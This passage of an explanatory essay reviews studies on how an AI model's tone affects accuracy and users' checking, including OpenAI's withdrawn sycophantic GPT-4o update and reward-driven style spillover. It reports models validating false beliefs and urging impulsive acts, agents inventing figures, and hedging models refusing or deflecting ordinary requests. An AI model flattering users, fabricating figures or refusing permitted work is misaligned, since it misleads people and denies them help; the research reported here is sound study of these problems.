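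It is less clear that tone caused the errors. The instructions for warm rewriting included "acknowledging and validating" users' feelings, so training taught the warm models to validate users as well as to be kind, while it taught the cold models to be direct. A model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs. If that explains most of the errors, a designer could perhaps avoid them and keep the friendly wording. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this.

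Prompting three of the original models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be warm. But when the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama 70B.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with 275 personas and found that in nine of the models, the more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. But taking on a persona generally made a model less sycophantic than it was without one. An agreeable persona can therefore be more sycophantic than a disagreeable one without being more sycophantic than the model is without a persona. This may explain why Han and colleagues found that models told to be agreeable gave way to users about as often as before.

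The warmth experiment suggests that OpenAI's narrow claim about ChatGPT could be true while the broad one is false. The warm models kept nearly all their measured capabilities and their refusals but gave more wrong answers. However, Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own versions of models from 2024 and did not test ChatGPT's settings, which may work differently. A direct test would ask ChatGPT the same factual questions with warmth set to More, Default and Less. Some questions should come with a sad message or a mistaken belief, since ordinary tests would miss much of the effect. OpenAI's help pages give no error rates for the settings.

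### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o meant to improve its default personality. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

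OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' reactions.

The GPT‑4o update did not isolate the effect of tone, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Rewarding what users liked could also have produced both the new manner and the bad advice. The update is better evidence about testing, since users' approval did not reveal the problem and may have helped cause it. OpenAI has since committed to treating personality problems as a reason to block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI also promised users a choice of default personalities.

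One of those personalities, Nerdy, later affected people who had never chosen it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training for Nerdy, in which the reward signal had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

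OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company suspects that some of the model's replies, including ones that mentioned goblins, became training examples for later models. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered the style, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

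The goblin habit is harmless and is itself a matter of style, but a worse habit could spread the same way. If the training for a friendly personality happened to reward flattery, people who chose a neutral one might get some flattery too.

### Why a confident answer can mislead

Authority can also affect accuracy by changing how carefully people check an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction was to be authoritative, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with it. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

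| Instruction | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The increase the researchers found from uncertain to authoritative answers could be chance, because their percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 answers and 14 in 57. The gap between the crowdworkers' and the researchers' error rates is harder to dismiss, though the researchers acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges.

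The instructions changed more than the wording of the answers. Uncertain answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. Refusals rose from 3.5% with no instruction to 24% with the instruction to be uncertain. When someone asked for a sloe gin recipe, one uncertain model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. Designing an agent to be submissive may therefore make it less useful.

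In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed only a few words to separate tone from content. Their 800 participants each read one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The hedged versions contained words like "possibly", the neutral ones "likely" and the confident ones "definitely". Some explanations also contained a deliberate error.

Compared with neutral wording, confident wording multiplied the odds that a participant reported an error by e^−.49 ≈ .61. If half the readers of a neutral explanation reported an error, about 38% of those who read the confident version would. The analysis includes explanations without errors, and readers wrongly flagged about 15% of these, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Confident wording had no significant effect on agreement or trust, so a company that only asked users whether they trusted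 its agent would miss the drop in reported errors.

An authoritative style can mislead even if every fact stays the same, because it removes a warning. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges on 14 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones (the numbers are invented):

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Hedged answers | 8 | 14 | 36% |

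A user who notices that the hedged answers are wrong more often can check those 22 and rely on the rest. If the designer then makes the agent authoritative, the hedges disappear. The agent is still right 80% of the time, but every answer now looks like the plain ones, which used to be right 92% of the time, so the user can't tell which answers to check.

The hedges that real models lose may not have been so useful. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only .064 between the assertiveness of a model's wording and its internal certainty. Users can't easily tell this, and they respond strongly to the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which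 suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. That is too few to rank similar phrases, but enough to support the 92-point gap between the first phrase and the last.

### Hedges in the right places

If confidence discourages checking, a more hesitant agent might encourage it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For some, half of those answers began with a hedge.

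First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people agree with the system less and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker, non-significant effects. The submissive agents in the charity experiment used "I" heavily, so their hesitation is closer to the first-person hedges.

The benefit probably depended on how often the system was wrong. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right, and participants could look things up elsewhere. When half the answers are wrong, almost anything that sends people to another source will help. If a system is right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

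*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests better-placed hedges. When the researchers hedged exactly the wrong answers, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of right answers hardly changed. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were less accurate, marking 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones, and their effects on acceptance were not significant. With so few answers, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

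With a fixed authority setting, a submissive agent hedges often and an authoritative one rarely, however doubtful the answer is. Hedges are most useful to the reader when they appear only on doubtful answers, so a charity would do better to set its agent's general manner and its admissions of doubt separately.

### Arguments that look complete

Rational appeals have a similar weakness, because readers may take the presence of reasoning as a sign that it is sound. Park and colleagues inserted three kinds of error into their explanations, and readers noticed some much more often than others:

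| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the judgement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Most readers did not notice that a step was missing, and its absence barely affected whether they agreed with the conclusion. Readers who agreed were less likely to report an error. Some may have stopped checking because they liked the conclusion, while others may have disagreed because they had found the error.

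Park and colleagues did not compare statistics with stories, so we can't tell from their results which misleads people more. In the charity experiment, people rated the rational agents as more competent than the emotional ones, even though the rational agents had made up their figures.

A donor could check invented figures, but the optimistic hedgehog agent's omission is harder to catch because all the figures it gives are correct.
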